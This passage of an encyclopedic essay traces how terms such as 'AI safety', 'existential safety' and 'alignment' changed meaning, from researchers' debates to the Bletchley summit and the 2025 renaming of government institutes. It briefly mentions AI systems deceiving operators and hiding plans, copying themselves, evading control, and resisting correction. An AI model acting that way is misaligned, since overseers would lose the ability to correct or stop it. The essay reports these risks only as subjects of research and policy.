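| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model | B+ |

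A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. A company with an A (4.0) in five domains and an F (0) in existential safety would therefore average 3.3, a B+. That grade would be absurd if "AI safety" meant only preventing extinction, so the title uses the term in its broad sense, with "existential safety" as one part of it. The institute added two indicators for this edition, on major incidents and military use, and put both under current harms.

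The domains overlap. Risk assessment includes tests of whether a model can copy itself without human help, which also matters for extinction. The institute defines its existential safety domain as preparedness for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. That definition is based on the systems involved, whereas Critch defined existential safety by the size of the harm.

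Still, grading existential safety separately shows weaknesses that the overall grades hide. On the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, but got a D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine companies failed that domain. Critch had wanted a separate name partly so that existential safety would get its own attention.

### Short-term and long-term safety

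Before 2020, people often divided the field into short-term and long-term safety, as Russell and colleagues did in their research agenda. Krueger objects in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that these labels "baked in the assumption that existential risk was far off". The labels also grouped AI ethics, which covers topics such as fairness and transparency, with keeping cars from crashing, although almost entirely different people worked on the two.

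Critch had the same worry about timing. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had spent about five years pushing "AI x-safety" as a replacement for "(long-term) AI safety". Elsewhere on the forum, he explained that existential risks were not distant concerns "that can be procrastinated away". "Long-term" could be misleading, since Bowman's guide reported a consensus in the field that the risks could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, or as early as 2026, counting from 2022.

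Critch also called "AI safety" a "glomarization", meaning a refusal to confirm or deny something. This describes the ambiguity better than "euphemism" does, because people who use a euphemism usually expect the listener to understand what they mean. But this is Critch's interpretation of other people's behaviour, and the term would be ambiguous even if nobody intended it to be.

Another reason he preferred "existential" was that he thought almost anyone could understand and support preventing extinction without first joining the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, or accepting longtermism, the view that people's interests count equally whenever they live. For audiences who didn't know the word, he suggested "large scale risk".

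### AGI safety

"AGI safety", Muehlhauser's choice in 2014, still had defenders. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who preferred it to "AI alignment", argued in *Branding* that engineers, politicians and military leaders "perk up and start nodding and smiling" when they hear the word "safety", whereas "alignment" means nothing to them. The name "AGI safety" also covers work that isn't about giving an AI the right values, such as confining it, limiting it to particular tasks or forecasting when it will arrive. Byrnes thought "value alignment" was easy to misread. If love is a human value, people might expect an AI with human values to fall in love, when they actually want one that helps humans do so.

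Another participant in the discussion said a friend who had visited Washington reported that military leaders "distinctly do not like" the word "safety". Byrnes pointed to programmes named Safe Genes and Safe Documents at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A second-hand anecdote and a few programme names are not enough to show how officials react to the word. Muehlhauser's case for "safety" had also rested partly on its appeal to governments.

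"AGI safety" excludes self-driving cars by specifying the kind of machine, but it doesn't specify how large the harm is. A reader who replied to Critch on the forum liked the term but conceded that it didn't "immediately convey the high stakes".

### Alignment

"Alignment" was the most successful rival. An answer to the question *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* traces its spread from a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, who wrote of "the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016. In 2018 Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum opened. Russell never settled on the word and later wrote about "the problem of control".

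The person who asked the question had seen Yudkowsky and others recommend "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to mean other ethical and security concerns. Krueger's 2021 thesis supports this account. Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was "more specific to x-safety".

"Alignment" didn't stay a specific term for long. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains the change using GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate, but it didn't follow instructions because it had learned only to predict the next piece of text. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of English fruits with their French names, end it with "Apple", and let the model continue the pattern. OpenAI used alignment techniques to make such a model respond to a plain request, which turned it into a product.

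Many researchers who had never worried about extinction now used "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger and others had meant getting an AI to *want* to do it, which is different because an AI with the right aims can still fail for lack of skill. Krueger also separates alignment from "assurance", or knowing whether an AI is aligned, and complains that developers call a model aligned when they mean only that it seems aligned to them.

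A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. If the story is typical, the two words had exchanged meanings, and "alignment", which people had adopted to distinguish their work from ordinary product work, had become a name for product work.

### Safe at even odds

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, objected to the word "safety". In his October 2022 post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, he complained that people called him an "AI safety" researcher when he said he cared about "alignment". He suspected he would soon need to replace the word "alignment" too.

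Following Yudkowsky, Soares counted an AGI as safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A safety engineer would not recognise this definition, since an AGI right at that limit would kill over 500 million people in expectation. Soares explained his technical reason for it by comparison with a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Such a circuit is useful because, if each run is independent, an engineer can run it 10,000 times, take the majority answer, and be right about 98% of the time.

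The comparison is loose, because nobody can deploy an AGI 10,000 times and take a vote. Soares argued that anyone who understood a powerful AGI well enough to get the risk down to 50% could probably get it much lower. He required the AGI to be powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", when somebody else might destroy the world with an AGI. Without this requirement, a weak system would pass easily, as every AI system of 2022 would have.

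Soares thought "safety" encouraged people to forget this condition and aim for an AI that was harmless and useless. He also thought the word attracted people who would never accept a risk, however large the benefit, much as Yudkowsky had warned in 2014. He wanted humanity to eventually build superintelligence and use it to make the future go very well, and avoiding disaster was only part of that.

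One commenter replied that "AGI safety" was plausibly "the least bad option", which was almost exactly what Muehlhauser had concluded eight years earlier. The commenter reserved the term for the work of making AGIs that don't kill everyone and called the larger project "safe and beneficial AGI". Another commenter, aogara, questioned the assumption that a single AGI had to end the danger, arguing that stronger AI could protect people against weaker AI. If aogara was right, an AGI could be well worth having even if it failed Soares's test of usefulness.

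Soares's definition would also require calling an AGI safe if it killed thousands of people every year but was certain not to conquer humanity. A commenter raised this case in the discussion under another post, *Don't call it AI alignment*, and thought the public would be justifiably angry with anyone who called such an AGI safe. Much as Critch had, the commenter suggested "AI safety" for preventing major harm and "AI X-risk safety" for preventing the destruction or conquest of humanity.

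### ML safety

"ML safety" takes its name from machine learning, the method behind most modern AI. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt used the term in a 2021 paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained how many of the same problems bear on existential risk. They said the paper was meant for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

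Honesty, as they describe it, is a problem that can suit both audiences. An honest AI asserts only what it believes to be true. Nobody wants a model that gives deceptive information, so even a researcher with no interest in extinction has a reason to work on this. Hendrycks and his co-author added that a deceptive AI could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. They expected researchers to take up the problem soon, because "faithful outputs" was "a very easy sell to the ML community". By contrast, only a handful of people were working on "power-averseness", or training an AI not to gain more power than it needs.

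They also listed robustness, a problem Critch had expected companies to deal with anyway, and noted that Tesla still hadn't solved it despite using petabytes of data. They used this example in an argument about human extinction, without suggesting that cars were off the subject.

This is stronger evidence of choosing words to suit an audience than Critch's recollections of 2015 and 2016, because Hendrycks was describing his own paper. But it is evidence about what the paper left out, not about why its title says "ML safety". He and his co-author were also fairly open about it, since they gave their reasons on a public website.

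### AI notkilleveryoneism

Yudkowsky, who had picked "Friendly AI" at the start, is the likeliest source of the bluntest name, "AI Notkilleveryoneism". A critic of the movement writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that he coined it so that nobody could take the name over. AISafety.info credits "Eliezer Yudkowsky and others" only with using it facetiously. Neither source gives an occasion or a date. The name was in use by March 2023, when a post on MIRI's website referred to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The word in brackets suggests that even MIRI's readers might have needed the older name to understand the new one.

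According to the critic, people worried about extinction called themselves "AI safety" advocates until groups with smaller concerns "co-opted" the name. They switched to "alignment", and when the same thing happened to that name, they tried "notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. The critic's account of "alignment" matches Krueger's, but the critic omits that outsiders who used "AI safety" for small harms were using it in a sense that insiders had published.

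AISafety.info illustrates how meanings drift by citing a US Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs. Altman's statement referred to humanity's existence in plain words and used none of the disputed names, so a better name could hardly have prevented the misunderstanding.

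"Notkilleveryoneism" also covers less than the wider definition of "existential safety", because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship that keeps people alive. The word is a joke, which would have been a serious handicap with the officials and professors Muehlhauser had hoped to win over.

### Why no single name won

The names that spread were the ones people could use without taking a position on extinction, and for the same reason their meanings broadened. "AI safety" appealed to engineers and officials, and "alignment" to companies building chatbots, and each group applied the name to its own problems. A name that mentions extinction keeps its meaning better but puts off people who would otherwise join.

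Krueger writes that people had popularised "existential safety" to stop the dilution of "AI safety". According to Krueger, Yarin Gal, a research director at the UK institute, was willing to use the older name in his title but not the newer one. The newer name thus distinguished the institute's two research directors, although both could work under the word "Safety" in the institute's name at the time. Krueger doesn't report Gal's reasons, which may have concerned research interests rather than doubts about the risk.

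Nobody had the authority to settle the matter either. ISO and IEC can publish a definition of safety and expect standards writers to follow it, but researchers on AI risk could only try to persuade one another in blog posts and comment threads. Even supporters of a more exact name were lukewarm about the options. A commenter under *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger, who considered "AGI existential safety" the most popular of the fairly unambiguous terms and was content to use it until somebody found a better one.

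People in the field rarely needed a separate name for preventing extinction, because colleagues could usually tell from context what "AI safety" meant. Krueger reports that the term has "come full circle" and is again shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers other concerns. Critch predicted in 2020 that the narrow usage would fade as the field grew, but among insiders it evidently hasn't. They use "existential safety" when they need to distinguish extinction from smaller harms, as the Future of Life Institute does when it grades each separately.

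## Governments adopt the term, then some drop it, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the statement, so the narrow concern about extinction now appeared explicitly under the broad name "AI safety".

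According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign.

Several of the people involved had previously been more reticent. Amodei was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had advised against invoking extreme scenarios. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had left a full discussion of existential risk out of his 2021 paper on ML safety because many academics wouldn't have been receptive. Krueger, who had promoted the term "existential safety" with Critch, told Mattila in an interview, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he had initiated the statement.

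According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's short preamble explained that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In a LessWrong post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme. This supports Critch's recollection that extinction was an awkward topic, but it doesn't show that anyone had said "safety" to avoid mentioning it.

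"Euphemism" is a poor description of the usage after that date. A speaker might still say "safety" to avoid alarming a particular audience, but anyone who had followed the news could connect "AI safety" with extinction. The Center for AI Safety seems to use the term more broadly. Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risk", the phrase Critch had suggested for a group of very large risks that includes extinction. In the press release, the center also said it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

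### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing for policymakers, that "AI safety" was a contested term "with no consensus definition".

The UK government agreed that AI safety had no universal definition and offered its own. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes AI safety as preventing harm from AI and limiting whatever harm still occurs. It counts accidents as well as intentional harm, whether one person or the whole world suffers, and includes psychological and economic damage as well as physical injury. This broad sense of the term includes car crashes caused by AI.

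The summit covered a much narrower subject, "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The government chose to discuss the risks of misuse, such as a model helping somebody carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and of losing control over advanced systems. The government thought existing international processes and national governments could best deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation, and said it didn't mean to minimise them.

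Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the organisations governing AI safety don't apply the broad concept in practice. The summit appears to fit that pattern, but the government published its broad definition and its narrow agenda in the same document and explained why they differed, so the narrow agenda was a choice of priorities. In Haslanger's tardiness example, by contrast, nobody had announced the classroom's Wednesday rule.

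The government's discussion paper for the summit includes a chart of the summit's scope that doesn't clearly place self-driving cars. The chart includes frontier AI and "narrow" AI (systems that do one kind of task) with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes low-risk narrow systems. Driving software is narrow but not low-risk, since it can kill people, though the organisers were evidently thinking of capabilities like designing a pathogen. The paper's introduction mentions transport only as something AI could make "safer and cleaner".

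### What the official documents covered

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper rather than a statement of policy, sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It treated bias as a societal harm but also described discrimination as "a kind of alignment problem", because a biased system behaves in a way its developers did not intend.

It describes two ways people could lose control. They might hand over more and more decisions because AI was cheaper or better at making them, until taking the decisions back became too difficult. Or AI systems might seek influence, because a bad actor told them to or because they had acquired goals nobody intended. Many experts thought such a loss of control could be permanent and catastrophic, while many others thought it very unlikely.

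The paper also doubted that companies had enough incentive to prevent harm, since much of the harm would fall on other people, as it does with carbon emissions. Critch had expected commercial incentives to take care of robustness in self-driving cars. The two views are compatible because a robotaxi company loses passengers and permits when its cars crash, while a company whose model helps spread disinformation may lose very little.

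In another paper on frontier AI, the UK government wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

The summit's main product was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint text by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, published by the UK government. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI but doesn't mention extinction. The wording is more simply explained as a compromise between governments with different views of the risk than as a euphemism, since "catastrophic" covers extinction without asserting that it is possible.

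Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It set four priorities for the first tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, such as help with cybercrime or chemical weapons.
- **Societal impacts**, including biased outputs, loss of privacy and systemic discrimination.
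- **System safety and security**, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them.
- **Loss of control**, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The institute would not declare any system "safe", because its tests could not establish that. ISO and IEC had similarly warned that absolute safety doesn't exist.

All four documents concern misuse, but they differ on the other harms:

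| Document | Extinction | Bias | Misuse | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the summit | Not named; loss of control is a main topic | Acknowledged, but left to others | A main topic | Transport appears only as a benefit |
| Discussion paper | Loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic" | Included | Included | Not discussed |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Catastrophic" harm | Included | Included | Transport is a field in which AI poses risks |
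| Institute's scope | Loss of control could be "catastrophic and permanent" | Included | Included | Not a priority |

The Declaration comes closest to including car crashes, because it lists transport among the "domains of daily life" where people already use AI and says that AI poses significant risks in those domains. But its plan of action is about frontier AI, so the countries acknowledged the risk but planned no joint response to it. Driving regulators already existed, which may be why nobody thought a summit was needed for car crashes.

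The countries at Bletchley also agreed to a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio would lead the writing, and the new institute would provide the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger cites the report's index as a sign that "AI safety" covers more than existential risk.

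### Two readings of the summit

Two University of Oxford academics gave opposite accounts of what "safety" had meant at Bletchley. In the university's *Expert comment* (2023), a collection of reactions, the philosopher John Tasioulas said the Declaration had stretched the concept to cover human rights and the United Nations' development goals as well as catastrophe and threats to life, or "pretty much all values under the sun". Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that the organisers had defined safety "narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism".

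Mittelstadt accurately described what the summit concentrated on, but the government's published definition was very broad. Tasioulas was right that the Declaration endorses many values, though it doesn't clearly treat them all as part of safety. One sentence lists "safety" separately from fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, which would be redundant if safety already included them.

Tasioulas offered several explanations for why the term's meaning had stretched. Governments might have recognised that talk of existential risk was too restrictive, or such talk might have been a way to get attention in the first place. Or governments might have wanted a politically neutral notion "under which different factions could gather", which resembles Critch's reason for keeping the broad sense, that people could form alliances around it.

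American officials also wanted the word to have a broad meaning. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris called for governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes the speech.

People can apply "existential" to the existence of anything, although Critch had chosen the word because he thought its link with existence would keep its meaning stable. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023), one group concluded that frontier AI posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy". Democracy could end without human extinction, and its end would not necessarily mean a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

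### The case for a broader agenda

Two months before the summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, had urged the government to adopt an "expansive definition" of safety. They worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. They divided the harms that a global safety regime could reasonably cover into four groups:

| Type of harm | Examples |
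|---|---|
| Accidental | Self-driving car crashes; discrimination by software that sifts job applications |
| Misuse | People generating misinformation with a chatbot |
| Supply chain | Poor working conditions; damage to the environment |
| Structural | A few companies gaining too much power |

Car crashes were the first example in the first group. Davies and Birtwistle considered them an obvious case of what "AI safety" should mean. In their view, the people Critch had heard excluding car crashes from the term would have had to explain why.

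Their argument from other fields is less convincing. They wrote that safety in medicine, air travel and food protects values people care about, and gave the question "Will food stay affordable?" as an example. But a food inspector checks restaurants for salmonella and doesn't set their prices, and few people would call low prices a safety measure.

Davies and Birtwistle made a better argument about consequences, which was that governments dealing only with extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international rules, including those demonstrably hurting people. They also denied that the choice was zero-sum, since testing systems before release would help with many kinds of risk. Both points concern what governments should do, and governments can accept a broad definition without acting on it. By the end of October the British government had published the definition Davies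 and Birtwistle wanted but kept the agenda they had warned against.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, made a related case in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", published in *Science*. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, summarises it as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted more work on "sociotechnical" safety, which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For the Uber crash in Tempe, that would mean studying the operator and the managers as well as the software.

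Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list that includes the *Science* article, points out that safety engineers have long worked this way. The White House had combined the two traditions in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the Blueprint applied the engineers' idea of keeping risk within an acceptable threshold to discrimination and other unintended harm.

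The sociotechnical view rules out treating safety as a property of software alone, but it doesn't by itself make the subject broader. A researcher could study only extinction and still take this view, as Critch and Krueger did when they described an economy of AI-run companies that nobody controlled.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that congressional hearings and newspaper articles had increasingly framed AI safety as protection against extinction. Kasirzadeh feared that this could persuade the public that safeguards mattered only in extreme situations, and put off practical lawmakers who disliked anything that sounded like science fiction. Kasirzadeh wrote that people could agree that "autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits", even though they might never agree on the probability of extinction.

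Kasirzadeh answered the objection that present-day fixes won't work on superintelligence by saying that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This is a good argument for starting with current systems, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

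### Safety against ethics

Some writers preferred separate terms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) characterises AI safety by its focus on existential risk, while AI ethics deals with present-day concerns such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, copyright and AI's energy use. He calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis" and accepts that there are grey areas.

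Häggström's description of how people divide up the work is fair, but it has no obvious place for car crashes. They would fall under ethics because they are a present-day harm, yet an ethicist is not the first person most people would ask to fix a car's brakes.

The division isn't obvious to newcomers either. Häggström quotes Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

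Häggström thinks that is an exaggeration, and that the hostility comes mainly from a fear of losing attention. In the Oxford collection, for example, Lulu Shi called the emphasis on extinction dangerous because it distracted from harms such as surveillance. Häggström found far fewer complaints from the safety side, though he mostly counts himself on that side.

Whether attention to one field reduces attention to the other depends on whether total interest is fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 30 on safety and 70 on ethics. If they never print more than 100, 20 extra articles on safety mean 20 fewer on ethics. But if excitement about safety raises the total to 150 and half are on ethics, ethics gains five articles.

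Häggström cites two preliminary studies suggesting that attention to AI safety increases concern for AI ethics. In one, attention to AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after two open letters about AI risk, though other events that year could explain the rise. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing ethical problems. If these results hold up, the fear of being crowded out was a poor reason to fight over the name.

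### Britain's AI Security Institute

Governments began to drop the word "safety" from official names in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

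Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the change matched "public expectations" of such an organisation. He said his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including one that funded technical and social remedies for discrimination.

In engineering, "security" usually means protection against deliberate attack, and "safety" includes accidents. Taken literally, the new name would leave out an AI system that escaped human control with no attacker involved. Kyle didn't intend that, since he warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

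Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with its original scope, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. After its first year, the AI Safety Institute had reported that its tests covered impacts on society. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. That may well be true of most of its work, but the government had removed bias from its scope.

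The Ada Lovelace Institute was disappointed. Michael Birtwistle, who co-wrote its 2023 appeal for a broad definition, said the government seemed to be turning from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

When the AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name, it kept more of its work relevant to extinction than of its work on bias. It lists alignment, control and "autonomy" among its research areas, and the last of these includes whether AI systems can copy themselves and evade people's attempts to control them. It also studies how AI might influence people and how society could become more resilient. The change brought the institute somewhat closer to the narrow sense of "AI safety", preventing human extinction, although it also works on fraud and child abuse, which are far from extinction risks.

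### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States also had an AI Safety Institute, and on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

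The center would still test AI for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for backdoors in foreign systems. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

"Demonstrable" appears to exclude extinction from the list, since nobody can demonstrate it in advance. But testers can demonstrate some of the abilities that would make extinction possible, such as helping to create a pathogen, so testing may change less than the wording did.

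Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The announcement supports both readings, because Lutnick kept the testing of dangerous capabilities but also gave the center the job of promoting industry.

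### "Wokeness"

Krueger gives a harsher explanation in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He writes that people had conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness", a disparaging term for left-wing attitudes to race and gender. In his view, the Trump administration and technology companies then used the association to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He thinks this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models. He adds that later studies found the models biased against conservatives, which should have made bias a concern for both parties.

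Krueger gives no examples and admits he isn't sure how well the tactic worked. The official statements lend him some support. Lutnick spoke of censorship, and the British announcement listed "freedom of speech" with bias among the things the institute would not focus on. Both governments evidently wanted to make clear that their testers would not police what AI says. But neither announcement dismisses the danger of extinction, and Kyle told Parliament that risks from the models themselves could not be ignored.

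The governments argued that a testing body should concentrate on the gravest threats to the public and leave other problems to other offices. Britain's Conservative government had given much the same reason for keeping bias off the summit's agenda in 2023, before Labour came to power and before Donald Trump returned to office. The American government relied more on arguments about competition, and Krueger's suspicion that officials associated "safety" with unwelcome regulation is easier to believe in its case.

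Krueger also criticizes the British institute for reasons unrelated to its name. He told Mattila that he had left in early 2024, a year before the renaming, partly because he couldn't continue speaking to the public about the risks. He also thought the institute's safety tests were immature and gave "false assurances".

### After the renamings

The summits changed their name as well. The Bletchley Declaration had referred to "future international AI Safety Summits", but the summit in Paris in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the one in 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit. The argument about scope continued at the summits. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* records a session at the AI Impact Summit on how discussions of AI safety should move beyond purely technical questions, as Lazar and Nelson had asked.

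In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute continued to press the government on what "safety" means. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a planned AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Apart from the institute's name, the description contains neither "safety" nor "security". Officials can still discuss the gravest risk without using either word. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of Parliament, which draws on the institute's December 2025 report, says some experts think losing control of AI could be an existential risk if it gained power over weapons or financial systems.

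## What studies found the field to contain

Between 2023 and 2026 several groups of researchers tried to measure what "AI safety" covers. Some counted papers, while others studied the people who use the name. Their answers differed widely, partly because each group first had to decide what counted as AI safety.

### A review of 383 papers

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who feared that talk of extinction would put off practical lawmakers, reviewed the published research with Bálint Gyevnár of the University of Edinburgh. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they questioned the idea that work on AI safety necessarily involves existential risk. They thought this idea could shut out researchers with other reasons for making AI safe.

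They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, and finished on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. To match, a paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain all of the following:

- a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning"
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete"

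The last list also included "model" and "data", which are so common in AI research that it probably excluded very little.

The search produced 2,666 unique papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations. They screened all of these, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or had results that applied only to one area of use.

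They then mapped which terms tended to appear together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four clusters:

- **Human and social concerns**, such as trust, accountability and health. This was the largest cluster.
- **Safe reinforcement learning**, or training an agent through rewards while keeping it within set limits.
- **Supervised learning**, mostly teaching a system to classify things from labelled examples, even when some of the data are wrong.
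- **Adversarial attacks**, in which somebody designs an input to fool a system, and defences against them.

They also sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed, using eight types adapted from a scheme by Google DeepMind:

| Type of risk, most common first | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier learns from wrongly labelled pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions |
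| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what a system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a safety limit while trying things out |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody plants bad examples in the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent rewrites its own code or resists correction |

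The papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety covered far more than preventing extinction and continued the work of older safety fields. For example, they compared research on noisy data with engineers' work on aircraft reliability. They said they did not want to diminish concern about existential risk.

### How the search shaped the result

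Four invented papers show what the method could and couldn't find:

| Invented paper | Would the search find it? | Would the reviewers keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| A robust machine learning model for mislabelled photographs | Yes | Yes, if it gives safety as a motive |
| Could a superintelligence end humanity? | Only if it also mentions safety, robustness or alignment | Probably |
| Racial bias in a machine learning model for hiring | Only if it also mentions safety, robustness or alignment | Only if it gives safety as a motive |
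| Safe lane changes by reinforcement learning | Yes | Not if the method suits only cars |

Statisticians often call a method "robust" if it still works when some of the data are wrong. A search for the word will find many papers about noisy data, so it isn't surprising that noise and outliers came first. The screening partly corrected for this by also requiring papers to explain why safe AI was needed.

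The search terms probably hid some of the field's breadth as well, since they did not include "bias", "fair" or "privacy".

The rule against papers about a single area of use was reasonable for a review of general methods, but it could have removed much of the research on the dangers of AI driving, which are among the most familiar. Including those papers would have strengthened the study's case for a broad view of AI safety, because the field would have looked even broader. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers for being too specialised, whatever the size of the harm, which was a different reason from that of the people who told Critch that car navigation wasn't AI safety.

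More seriously, the review left out online forums and most preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledged this, and named LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central places for discussing AI safety. Critch had complained that people on those two sites used "AI safety" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A search of academic databases would miss much of what they wrote.

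Sorting papers by technical problem also makes it hard to tell how many were about extinction. A paper on badly specified goals would go under "system misspecification" or "lack of control enforcement" whether its author was worried about minor accidents, such as a broken vase, or about human extinction. Fear of extinction may therefore have inspired more papers than the small number that discuss it directly.

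The review shows that a great deal of research fits the broad sense of "AI safety", but not that the people doing it think of themselves as working in one field. A researcher who makes a classifier cope with mislabelled photographs, for example, may never have used the phrase. Even a perfect search would not show how people use it.

### Adding the laboratories' papers

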